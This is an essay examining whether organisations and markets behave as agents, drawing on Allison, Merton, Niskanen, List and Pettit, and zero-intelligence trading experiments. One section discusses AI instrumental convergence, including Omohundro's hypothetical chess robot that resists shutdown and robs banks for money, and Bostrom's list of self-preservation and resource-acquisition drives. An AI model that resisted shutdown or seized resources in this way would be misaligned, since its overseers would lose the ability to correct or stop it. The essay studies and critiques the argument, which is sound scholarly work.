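Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, examined the events of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Analysts usually explained a government's action by what it wanted to achieve. In one of Allison's alternatives, a government is a loose collection of organisations that carry out rehearsed routines. Leaders can choose among the routines and disturb them, but can rarely replace them in time.

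In his account of the American response, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba and whose procedures aimed at guaranteed success. Its planners treated the missiles as "mobile", so they thought that only extensive bombing would destroy them all. Their plan called for as many as 500 sorties, against airports and storage depots as well as the missile sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days, and the surgical strike became an option again. On this account, Kennedy and his advisers chose between a strike and a blockade by relying on a classification that the planners had used and that they themselves had not examined.

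The classification may not have been decisive, however. Allison also reports that the advisers objected on moral grounds to a surprise attack, which they called a "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

He also attributes the late discovery of the missiles to routine. An American agent in Cuba saw the back of one on 12 September, but his report took nine days to reach the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By then American intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send such missiles. On 4 October a committee approved a spy flight over western Cuba, and the CIA and the Air Force then argued for days over whose pilot should fly it. The plane took its photographs on 14 October.

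Some of the delay was more deliberate than this suggests. Officials had restricted flights over Cuba because they feared the outcry if they lost a plane. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, the agency's director, John McCone, demanded a return to sweeping flights and got only a curtailed one. McCone and the other officials seem to have weighed the risks and disagreed.

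The Soviet side may be a better example of routine. To keep the destination secret from its own troops, the Soviet military gave some units winter clothing for a voyage to the Caribbean. But the soldiers who built the missile sites didn't try to hide them from spy planes they knew about. Heitchue (2022) attributes this failure to standard practice. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein is more sceptical of the whole approach and argues that even the 1999 revision of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis.

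If Allison is right about routines, they make an organisation less like an agent, because it keeps following its rules when circumstances change, as a thermostat does. He writes that the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. For example, the US Navy at Pearl Harbor did much the same on 7 December 1941 as on the day before, despite a war warning in late November.

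Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that simple rules don't have to produce simple behaviour. A disaster relief agency can work entirely from a manual and still do something different every week, because disasters differ. They also describe an administrator who can use either of two methods and becomes more likely to repeat a method after it succeeds and less likely after it fails. Suppose one method works 80% of the time and the other 60%. If the administrator learns equally fast from success and failure, the better method's share of use in the long run is

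$$\frac{1 - 0.6}{(1 - 0.8) + (1 - 0.6)} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Someone who knew the odds and wanted only to succeed would use the better method every time. But if the odds reversed, the administrator's habits would eventually reverse too, without any change to the rule. So an organisation that runs on routines can still adapt if its rules respond to results.

### Rules that become ends

Decisions divided among members can produce an outcome nobody wanted without anyone's aims changing. In goal displacement, the aims do change, and following a rule or keeping the organisation going replaces the purpose it was meant to serve. The best-known account is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957).

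Merton argues that an office needs its staff to behave reliably to be efficient, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules. It instils more devotion than the work needs, as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Over time, officials come to value the rules for their own sake. When an unforeseen case arises, they apply the rules anyway, even if this defeats the rules' purpose.

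Pensions, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority strengthen the habit by rewarding officials who keep to the rules. But Merton thought that pride in their craft, which he said even pickpockets have, made officials resist change more than self-interest did.

His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalisation bureau ruled that his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted his residence. It explained that it could not treat the expedition's base as American soil because that would mean taking a position on an international question.

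This explanation makes the example less clear than Merton suggests. A government has good reason not to let its naturalisation clerks settle territorial claims in Antarctica, so the officials may have been serving a second purpose rather than following a rule for its own sake. A single newspaper report also cannot show how often goal displacement happens. Merton's account of how it happens is plausible, but it depends on officials coming to care about the rules themselves, so they do hold these ends even though nobody decided that the rules should become ends.

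### Rewarding a measure

An organisation can also go wrong without any member's aims changing. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted loyal customers who used it for many services, so its managers set account sales targets for branch staff. Staff earned bonuses for meeting the targets and risked losing their jobs if they fell short. In 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice, which had brought in only about $2.6 million in fees.

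The executives presumably wanted profit and the staff wanted to keep their jobs, and neither group had any use for accounts that customers hadn't asked for. But the bank's sales operation increased the number of accounts even where this harmed its customers and eventually its owners. It was also more inventive than a routine, because individual employees understood the target and looked for ways to reach it. They made up email addresses and moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look active.

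### Positions of the organisation's own

The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has intentions of its own because it has a "corporate internal decision structure", made up of a chart showing who answers to whom and the rules by which a decision counts as the corporation's. As Fourie explains, French thought this structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. For example, three managers might approve buying a warehouse because one wants more storage, one expects land prices to rise and one owes the seller a favour. If the minutes record the need for storage, that is the company's reason, although only one of the managers shares it.

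A corporation's legal form can also give it an end that the people in charge would rather not pursue. Kuipers cites the case of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, whose directors tried to protect its culture in ways that reduced its value for stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that they had to promote that value because they had chosen a for-profit form. One owner did support this end, since the court was protecting another stockholder, eBay.

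*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) showed that a group's position can depart from its members' views even when every member is rational and no outsider interferes. Suppose a committee of three has to judge whether P is true, whether Q is true, and whether both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
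| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". A committee that adopted every majority view would therefore contradict itself. To be consistent, it must overrule a majority, either by accepting "P and Q" or by rejecting P or Q.

Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. If P is "there was a valid contract" and Q is "the defendant's conduct broke it", the defendant wins when the judges vote on liability but loses when they vote on P and Q separately.

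List and Pettit proved that other voting procedures have the same problem if they meet three conditions. The procedure must work for every possible combination of rational individual judgements. Its result must not depend on who holds which view (anonymity). And two propositions with the same supporters must get the same verdict (systematicity). No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be consistent and complete and include everything they imply.

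The committee of three shows why. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity together require the committee to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the committee rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, which the committee has also rejected.

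A group that wants consistency must therefore give something up. It can let a chair decide, which violates anonymity. It can vote on P and Q and derive the rest, which violates systematicity. It can require a larger majority. With three questions, a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions, but a committee of three would then need unanimity and would reach no view on anything in the table. Finally, members can try to bring their views closer together through discussion. If they can be arranged from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents, majority voting gives the same judgements as the member in the middle.

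A group can even decide to do something that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine a company owned by its three workers, who are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each premise, so if the company votes on the premises, it gives up the pay rise.

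This is the most literal example of an organisation adopting an end that no member chose, but it is invented and depends on the workers voting honestly. Any of them could block the sacrifice by voting against a premise they believed. The workers also have to care more about consistent reasoning than about getting their way on the final question.

Groups often have to make connected decisions months apart, which makes conflicts of this kind harder to foresee. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If most members then oppose cutting other spending in September, the party must either accept the cuts anyway or go back on one of its earlier votes.

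The workers' company takes its position because of how its members voted on the premises and the procedure they adopted, so none of this requires a group mind. But you can't learn the company's view on the pay rise just by asking the members for their own. The result also concerns judgements more than goals. Consistent judgements help a group pursue a goal, but a court can reason consistently about contracts without pursuing one. Whether a group is an agent therefore still depends on how it responds when circumstances change.

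### Firms without aims

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that a firm has no aims. They described it as a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts among managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They wrote that a firm behaves like a market, and that people who would never attribute motives to the wheat market mistakenly attribute them to firms.

Some explanations start from what each person stands to gain. A manager who owns a whole firm bears the full cost of a luxurious office. If she sells 90% of the shares, she bears only 10p of each pound spent on it and has a reason to spend more. Her shareholding explains the extra spending better than the idea that the firm has developed a taste for luxury, because it also predicts that she will spend less if she buys the shares back.

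Jensen and Meckling are right that we shouldn't infer what a firm wants from what it does, but this doesn't show that firms never have aims. An account of the individuals can be correct while a simpler model that treats the firm as one agent also predicts how the firm will respond to changes, as the model of the actor and critic did. The contracts that make up a firm include its charter and voting rules, so a firm as Jensen and Meckling describe it can contain all of French's decision structure.

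Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations with even less purpose in 1972. In their "garbage can" model, problems, solutions and people drift in and out of meetings, and decisions depend largely on which of them happen to be there at the same time. A university might buy new software because a professor who admires it attended a meeting about admissions. Cohen, March and Olsen simulated an organisation in which people and problems moved to whichever decision looked closest to being settled. Many decisions solved nothing because they were made before the relevant problems had arrived or after they had moved elsewhere.

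If an organisation works like this, no goal will predict its choices, and it is not an agent. But Cohen, March and Olsen were describing organisations in which goals are unclear, members don't understand how the work gets done, and people come and go. They thought this description fitted universities well and other organisations some of the time. The model therefore counts against treating every organisation as an agent, but has little bearing on a company with one product and a stable board.

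A third view is that talk of a group's aims is only shorthand for the aims and acts of its members. H. D. Lewis took this position shortly after the Second World War, during the debate over whether the Germans were guilty as a nation. According to Fourie, Lewis held that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do.

The simplest version of this view fails for the workers' company. "The company favours giving up the pay rise" cannot be short for "most of its members favour it", since none of them do. A defender of Lewis could say that it is short for "the members accepted these premises by majority vote and had agreed to accept whatever conclusion followed". That seems correct, so the paradox doesn't refute him. But the longer an organisation's record of decisions and the more complicated its procedures, the harder it is to spell out the full version, and the more useful it is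 to predict the organisation from its stated positions.

### The members are agents

Kuipers defines a corporate entity as something "constituted out of other intelligent agents". The chief weakness of organisations as a precedent for agency from non-agentic parts is that their members are already agents. In each of the cases above, the members had goals and could reason about them. Kennedy's advisers wanted the missiles gone, Merton's officials wanted secure careers, and the bank's employees looked for ways to meet their targets. List and Pettit assume that every member of the group has a complete and consistent set of judgements.

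Even organisations with strict rules rely on staff who have goals and do more than follow the rules. In a work-to-rule protest, employees do exactly what their instructions require and nothing else, and the work slows down or stops. Normally, they also notice mistakes, interpret vague instructions and make exceptions, which gives the organisation its flexibility.

Organisations show at most that agents who follow rules can form another agent. They do not by themselves show that agency can arise from parts that have none. The voting paradox is the only result here that would hold without agents, since it needs only yes-or-no judgements, which three measuring instruments could supply. But the instruments would do nothing to keep their combined readings consistent, and somebody would have to choose how to combine them.

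## Do organisations seek survival and growth whatever their purpose?

To predict the position of a group like the workers' company, we need to know its procedures as well as its members' views. Some of what an organisation does may be easier to predict. If almost any goal is easier to reach for an organisation that still exists and has money, we could expect organisations to try to survive and grow whatever their purpose. Writers on AI have made this argument about machines. Organisations are a good test of it because a great many have existed and many of them have since closed.

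### The argument from goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible. It can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. It could also use money to hire chess tutors, so it has a reason to get money, by robbing banks if necessary.

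Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as such aims. He repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

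The argument applies only to a system that acts on a final goal, and the goal has to concern the future. Suppose reaching the goal is worth $V$ to an agent, and its chance of being reached is $p$ if the agent survives and $q$ if it doesn't. Then it makes sense to resist a shutdown at cost $c$ only if

$$(p - q)\,V > c.$$

For the chess robot, $q$ is zero. For a program that has just finished translating a sentence, $p$ and $q$ are equal, because nothing that happens to the program afterwards affects the translation. They are also equal for an agent whose goal has been fully achieved, or whose work somebody else would do just as well. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) criticises many discussions for dropping the condition and applying the argument to any sufficiently intelligent system, whether or not it acts on final goals.

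Bostrom mentions two further limits that matter for organisations. An agent that can make copies of itself may not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goals carries on. An agent that competes with others of similar power may lose more than it gains by acquiring more resources.

In a 2007 talk, Omohundro said that corporations already act very much like intelligent agents that maximise profit. If so, his argument should apply to them.

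### Party officials and their posts

The sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 (*Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, Jacobin, 2024). The party wanted to end the rule of the few over the many. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels argued that a few people had come to rule the party itself, and that the same would happen in every large organisation.

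He thought this began with practical difficulties. Ten thousand members can't meet in one place to settle every dispute, so they elect delegates. As the work becomes more complicated, the party needs people who understand the law and can write a good letter, and starts paying them to work full time. The members see only summary reports, so they can no longer check what the officials do. After a few years, the officials seem to have a right to their posts.

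The officials also had a lot to lose. Michels reported that of 141 students at the party's school in Berlin, which opened in 1906, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. He noted that students in the last group were apt to resent the party for it. An official who risked going back to manual labour had good reason to protect the party even if its survival did nothing for socialism, and Michels concluded that the organisation had turned from a means into an end.

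But the party's members gave a different reason for putting the organisation first. According to Michels, even the most radical of them held that organisation was the only means of achieving socialism, so democracy should give way if it conflicted with organisation. This is the same reasoning as the chess robot's. We can't tell from what the members said whether this was their real reason or a respectable excuse for keeping their jobs.

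Michels's conclusion is also mainly about who governs an organisation rather than whether it tries to grow, and he relied heavily on evidence from one political party. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception, the American printers' union, where two organised parties competed for office and regularly defeated each other. Printers had well-paid work to return to, so an officer who lost an election didn't lose much. This supports Michels's view that officials cling to office because of what they would lose, but it counts against his claim that oligarchy is inevitable.

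### Why a government bureau might grow

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that government bureaus tend to grow regardless of their function. Growth brings a bureau's leaders power, income and prestige, and it helps the bureau attract able staff. It also reduces quarrels, because one official can rise without pushing another down.

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the US Defense Department, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

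1. The head of a bureau may want a higher salary, a better reputation, more power or more jobs to hand out. All of these tend to increase with the bureau's budget, and the head can't pocket any money the bureau saves. We can therefore treat the head as trying to get the largest possible budget.
2. The legislature that pays for the bureau's work has no other supplier and doesn't know what the work really costs. The bureau does know, and also has a good idea of how much the legislature would be willing to pay.
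3. The bureau can therefore offer a fixed amount of work for a fixed budget and refuse to discuss anything smaller. The legislature accepts if the work is worth at least as much as the budget.
4. The bureau has to cover its costs, so it expands until the total value of its work has fallen to the total cost.

Suppose a bureau inspects factories. The legislature values $Q$ inspections at $100Q - Q^2$ thousand pounds, and each inspection costs 60 thousand. The net benefit, $40Q - Q^2$, is greatest at 20 inspections, which cost £1.2 million and are worth £1.6 million. But the bureau proposes 40 inspections for £2.4 million, exactly what they are worth. It ends up twice as large as it should be, and the £400,000 net benefit has disappeared. (If each inspection cost less than 50 thousand, the bureau would stop at 50 inspections, because the legislature would pay less in total for any more.)

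The doubling depends on the bureau having all the bargaining power. A legislature that can audit the bureau, or ask a private firm for a price, doesn't have to accept the offer. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large bureaus. He thought many would rather work in a small office close to ministers and hand the routine work, with its large budget, to somebody else.

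The political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected tests of the theory in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). The tests gave fairly good support to the claim that bureaus ask for larger budgets, but less to the claim that they get them. They also found little evidence that officials in growing bureaus had better pay or careers than others, which weakens the first step of the argument. Requests for larger budgets are weak evidence of motive, since an inspector who cares only about safe factories would also ask for more inspectors. In the same book, Niskanen gave up the assumption that heads maximise the total budget. He now thought they wanted the money left over after paying for the work the legislature expected. A head can increase that surplus by cutting costs, without making the bureau larger.

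### A charity that outlived its disease

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Its volunteers collected small donations across the United States, and it paid for the work that led to Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine was effective. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects and arthritis, and it continues as the March of Dimes.

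The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), published before the foundation announced its new purpose. Many of them already expected it to move on to another disease. Sills treated this as one goal succeeding another, which differs from goal displacement because the foundation had largely achieved its old purpose.

The foundation shows that an organisation can outlive its purpose, and people often cite it as proof that organisations want to survive. But it fits instrumental convergence badly, because it gave up its goal and continued to exist. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's final goals, which he considers in a sense even more fundamental than survival. An agent that wanted only to defeat polio would have gone on vaccinating people and caring for patients until that work was done, and then would have had no reason to exist.

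A defender of instrumental convergence could say that the foundation's real goal was always children's health, and that survival would therefore make sense because a national network of volunteers takes years to build. Some of the foundation's leaders may have had that goal. But if we can widen the goal every time an organisation changes direction, no change of direction could count against the theory.

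Some organisations close when their work is finished. The businessman Chuck Feeney wanted his foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, to spend all its money during his lifetime, so saving money to last longer would have defeated its purpose. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020.

### How long organisations last

In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that 251 of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, estimated from data on more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 that half of any group of such companies would disappear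 within about ten and a half years.

| Study | Organisations | Result | Deaths per year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies that existed in 1923 | 85% alive after 50 years | 0.3% |
| Lewis | US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 59% ended by 1997 | 3.8% |
| Daepp and colleagues | Listed North American companies | Half gone in 10.5 years | 6.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two researchers chose their agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were founded and closed between those years. His 1923 list also excluded agencies that had already closed. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year, and half close after five years while the rest never close. After 50 years there are 250 permanent agencies and 25 short-lived ones. Fifty years later, 250 of those 275 agencies, or 91%,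 are still open. But if we had followed every agency founded during the second 50 years, we would find that 225 out of 500, or 45%, had closed.

Kaufman also looked only at agencies within executive departments, and Lewis suspects that independent ones are less secure. Some of the difference may also be real, because older agencies were more likely to have been created by statute, and Lewis found that such agencies were about half as likely to be ended in a given year as those created by executive action.

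The figures also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis left out agencies that only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body, but he counted those whose name, location and functions all changed, even if the staff and some of the work continued. For example, the National Biological Service lost its independence in the 1990s, but most of its people and functions went to the US Geological Survey. Although the organisation ended, an agent that cared only about the biological work might not have objected.

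Many companies in the study by Daepp and colleagues disappeared because other companies bought them. If a buyer offers shareholders more than the company would earn for them on its own, a company that aims at profit should accept and stop existing. So even Omohundro's profit-maximising corporation would not always try to survive.

These death rates don't measure how hard organisations try to survive. Most rabbits die young even though they try very hard to stay alive. A high death rate does show that whatever effort organisations make often fails, while a low one may be due more to their surroundings than to anything they do.

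### Three explanations of survival

Suppose an agency has lasted 80 years. One explanation is that it acts on its purpose, and those who speak for it have correctly worked out that it can't serve that purpose if it closes. Another is that its staff have defended their jobs and status. Or neither may have had much effect, and the agency happened to last while we have forgotten the ones that closed.

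The first two explanations both predict that the agency will resist a threat if its work is still useful and its staff would lose their jobs. To tell the explanations apart, we would have to change one of these conditions at a time. If the work is finished but the jobs still depend on the agency, an agency acting on its purpose would close, while one serving its staff would look for something else to do. If the work still matters but the government guarantees everyone an equally good job elsewhere, staff who cared only about their jobs would stop resisting, but those committed to the work would continue.

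The polio foundation comes close to a test of what an organisation does when its work is finished, and it looked for something else to do. Attachment to the organisation explains this better than its original purpose does. Protecting jobs can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers had none to lose, but they may have valued the companionship and standing that the work gave them. The printers' union comes close to a test of what happens when officers have good jobs to go back to, and its officers gave up power more easily than Michels would have predicted.

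Companies provide a similar test when they have more money than good ways to spend it. Michael Jensen, one of the economists who called the firm a legal fiction, argued in 1986 that American oil companies were in this position after oil prices rose in the 1970s. Their managers kept spending heavily on exploration and bought businesses in other industries, although paying the money out would have been better for shareholders. If Jensen was right, the growth served the managers at the expense of the profit the companies were supposed to seek.

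To find out whether surviving organisations were just lucky, researchers have to follow organisations from their founding, including those that failed. Lewis's count did this for agencies, and much of their apparent immortality disappeared. Daepp and colleagues found that a listed company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. If some companies were much better at surviving than others, the weak ones would disappear first and the death rate of the rest would fall. A constant rate suggests that very old companies are mostly lucky, unless the benefits of experience cancel the harm from becoming out of date. At a constant death rate of 6.4% a year, about 37 of every 1,000 companies would last 50 years even if none were better at surviving than the others.

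Selection can also favour organisations with features that help them last, whether or not anyone chose the features for that reason. For example, an agency with offices in many congressional districts gives many politicians a reason to protect it. Their support helps explain why the agency survives, but it doesn't show that the agency opened the offices in order to survive.

An agency's survival also depends a good deal on people outside it. Lewis found that an agency was about 67% more likely to be ended in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it began. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, suggest that politicians hesitate to close an agency because the decision is irreversible and a replacement is costly. If so, an agency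 could last for decades without anyone inside it working to preserve it.

*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four …* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to close. It succeeded with the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes part of the difference to each agency's network of supporters. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, also fits Niskanen's theory poorly. Its chairman in the late 1970s, the economist Alfred Kahn, campaigned for the deregulation that left the board with little to do, and it closed in 1985.

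Organisations are therefore weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than their reputation suggests. Many do defend themselves and try to grow, but when members' interests conflict with the official purpose, those interests often explain the behaviour better. The members are agents, so instrumental convergence may still explain why a party official wants to keep his salary, which is useful for almost anything else he wants, even if the party has no goal of its own.

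### Growth without a will

Drexler uses the word "tropism" for a drift toward an outcome that nothing intends, and the word fits much of this behaviour. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he accepts that something like each of Bostrom's aims would appear in a large collection of AI services. Software that does valuable work without disrupting its own operation avoids being scrapped. Services acquire resources by competing for customers, or by theft and fraud. Competition improves both hardware and software. These tendencies come from what he calls "local functional incentives", and no part of the collection has to plan the result.

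Drexler argues that saying capable systems have a will because they drift toward growth is like saying an ecosystem or an economy has one. This may be a useful way to think about ecosystems and economies, but it doesn't make either of them an agent. He suspects that people defend the modest claim that capable systems drift toward growth, and then assume the much bolder claim that all those systems together behave like a single determined agent.

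Drexler calls it "essentially circular" to argue that a loose collection would turn itself into an agent because an agent is better at surviving and gaining resources. To become an agent for that reason, the collection would have to see that agency was useful for its ends and act accordingly, which only something very like an agent could do.

The circularity objection seems right, but it applies only to explanations in which the collection acts in order to become an agent. Selection can produce agents without anything aiming to create them, as it did with animals.

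A drift towards growth can also do harm even if growth never becomes a goal. If Niskanen's bureau doubles in size, taxpayers lose the whole net benefit of its work, even if its head believes that every inspection is needed. Drexler argues similarly in *The Resource Frame* that social media algorithms selected for engagement cause addiction and polarisation by optimising for measures that people chose, without pursuing goals of their own.

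A drift is also harder to stop when it involves people with a stake in it. If a legislature freezes a bureau's budget, its staff can look for savings to spend elsewhere or ask their supporters for help. If the owners fixed the retailer's advertising budget, its four tools probably wouldn't do anything similar, but a manager whose bonus depended on growth might.

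## Can a market act like an agent?

Jensen and Meckling used the wheat market as an example of something that plainly has no motives. A market has no charter, board or minutes from which we could learn its aims. Yet wheat tends to reach places where people are short of it, and economists have long described this as if somebody had arranged it.

### Prices in place of a plan

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that a merchant who invests for his own gain often promotes "an end which was no part of his intention". Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained how this can happen among people who know very little about one another. Suppose the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal. A canning firm sees the higher price and, without knowing why it rose, uses less tin, perhaps by switching to another metal. This raises the price of the other metal,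 so its users economise too. Within weeks, thousands of people have adjusted to an event that few of them know about.

Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market", even though nobody in it sees all of it. He added that a single mind with all the information might have arrived at the same solution. But the people in his example are far from simple. In his account, goods keep flowing because managers and traders who know their own business make deliberate adjustments every day. The example shows that agents can coordinate without a shared plan, but not how much the result depends on their intelligence.

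### Profit without profit-seekers

The economist Armen Alchian suggested in 1950 that how purposeful a market looks might depend very little on the intelligence of the people in it. He imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Before long, the only people still driving would be on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations had been on another road, different travellers would have kept going. Similarly, firms that happen to cover their costs stay in business, so an industry can look as if profit-seekers run it even if its managers are guessing.

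Selection of this kind needs something like heredity. Sidney Winter, another economist, objected in 1964 that it works only if firms keep doing whatever made them profitable. If a baker makes money one year because she guessed correctly how much flour to order, and she guesses again the next year, her survival doesn't improve the industry's ordering.

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that some regularities can arise without selection. If shoppers each have £12 to spend on bread and cheese and divide it at random, they spend an average of £6 each on bread, which buys six loaves at £1 each but only three at £2. The limit on their spending is therefore enough to make demand for bread fall when its price rises, as textbook theory predicts, even though none of the shoppers has compared bread with cheese.

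### Traders that bid at random

In an experiment published in 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder modeled how buyers and sellers agree on prices, which Becker had not done. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the experiment grew out of a course on computer trading he was teaching at Carnegie Mellon University. His students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode gave them a one-line program that named prices at random.

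The market was a continuous double auction, a design that many stock exchanges use in some form. Any buyer can announce a bid at any time, and any seller can announce an asking price. A new bid has to be higher than the current highest bid, and a new asking price lower than the current lowest. When a bid equals or exceeds an asking price, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price was announced first, and all other offers lapse.

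*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes experiments with three sets of traders: business students, unconstrained programs and constrained programs. Each market had 12 traders, half of them buyers. The experimenters privately told each buyer what a unit was worth to them, and each seller what a unit would cost to supply. These values and costs were the same for all three sets. The unconstrained programs chose any whole-number price from 1 to 200 at random. The constrained programs also chose at random, but a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it, and a seller never asked for less than its cost. None of the programs remembered or learned anything.

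Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total possible. Markets of students and markets of constrained programs both came close to 99%. Unconstrained programs did worse, and much less consistently. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) lists their efficiency in the five markets as 90.0%, 90.0%, 76.7%, 48.8% and 86.0%. Sunder says that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the constrained programs' success, and that they found many bugs but none that changed the result.

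### Three buyers and three sellers

A smaller market shows why random bidding can work. Three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £3. Three sellers can each supply one, at costs of £2, £4 and £9. The traders' total gain is largest if the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. Those buyers value the two items at £18 and the sellers' costs are £6, so the gain is £12. At any single price between £4 and £8, exactly these four would want to trade.

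Suppose instead that the traders meet in random pairs. The buyer names a random price between zero and her value $v$, the seller names one between his cost $c$ and £12, and they trade if her price is at least as high as his. When $v$ is greater than $c$, the chance of a trade is

$$\frac{(v-c)^2}{2v(12-c)}.$$

The £10 buyer and the £2 seller trade in 32% of their meetings, while the £10 buyer and the £9 seller trade in less than 2%. The most valuable trades are therefore likely to happen first. If the traders keep meeting until no profitable trade is left, they gain the full £12 about 92% of the time, and their average gain is £11.56, or 96% of the maximum. They gain less when a trader who should have been left out trades early. For example, the £3 buyer may buy the £2 seller's item, and the £8 buyer may then be left with only the £9 seller.

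Without the limits, the £3 buyer can pay £9. If everyone trades, the total gain is £21 of value minus £15 of cost, or £6, no matter who buys from whom, and efficiency is 50%.

The traders also need many attempts, because even the best-matched pair fails to agree in 68% of its meetings. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that traders can keep drawing new prices and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough to make the auction efficient. The double auction still does better than other ways of trading one unit at a time.

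### How much the auction explains

Gode and Sunder attributed the high efficiency to market discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the crucial limit, the refusal to trade at a loss, belongs to the traders and not to the market's rules. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than an item is worth to her, because the auctioneer doesn't know what it is worth to her. In their view, a program that refuses every losing trade is already rational in an important sense, and the experiment shows that this rationality matters.

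They seem to be right about where the limit belongs. This changes what the experiment shows about auctions but little of what it shows about simple parts, because refusing to bid above a fixed number takes no more agency than a thermostat has.

The evidence for the claim that prices settled down is weaker. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how much prices varied within a trading period, and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 for the constrained programs and 1.70 for people. The programs' prices become less variable during a period, as the traders with most to gain finish trading, but each new period starts with as much variation as the last one did.

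*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price was right only because supply and demand in the original markets were roughly mirror images. Suppose every seller has a cost of £50 and together they offer more than buyers want. Competition should bring the price down to £50. But random sellers never ask for less than £50 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price has to be above £50. Cliff and Bruten's own programs, which adjust their profit margins in response to other traders' offers, came much closer to the prices human traders reach.

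Random traders can distribute goods well even at the wrong prices. In the equal-costs example in *Time Matters* (2021), the items still go to buyers who value them at more than £50, and the total gain is the same whichever seller supplies them, so the example doesn't show the failure of efficiency that the paper describes. Rules for matching offers, together with a refusal to trade at a loss, can be enough to get goods to the people who value them most, and this part of the 1993 result still holds.

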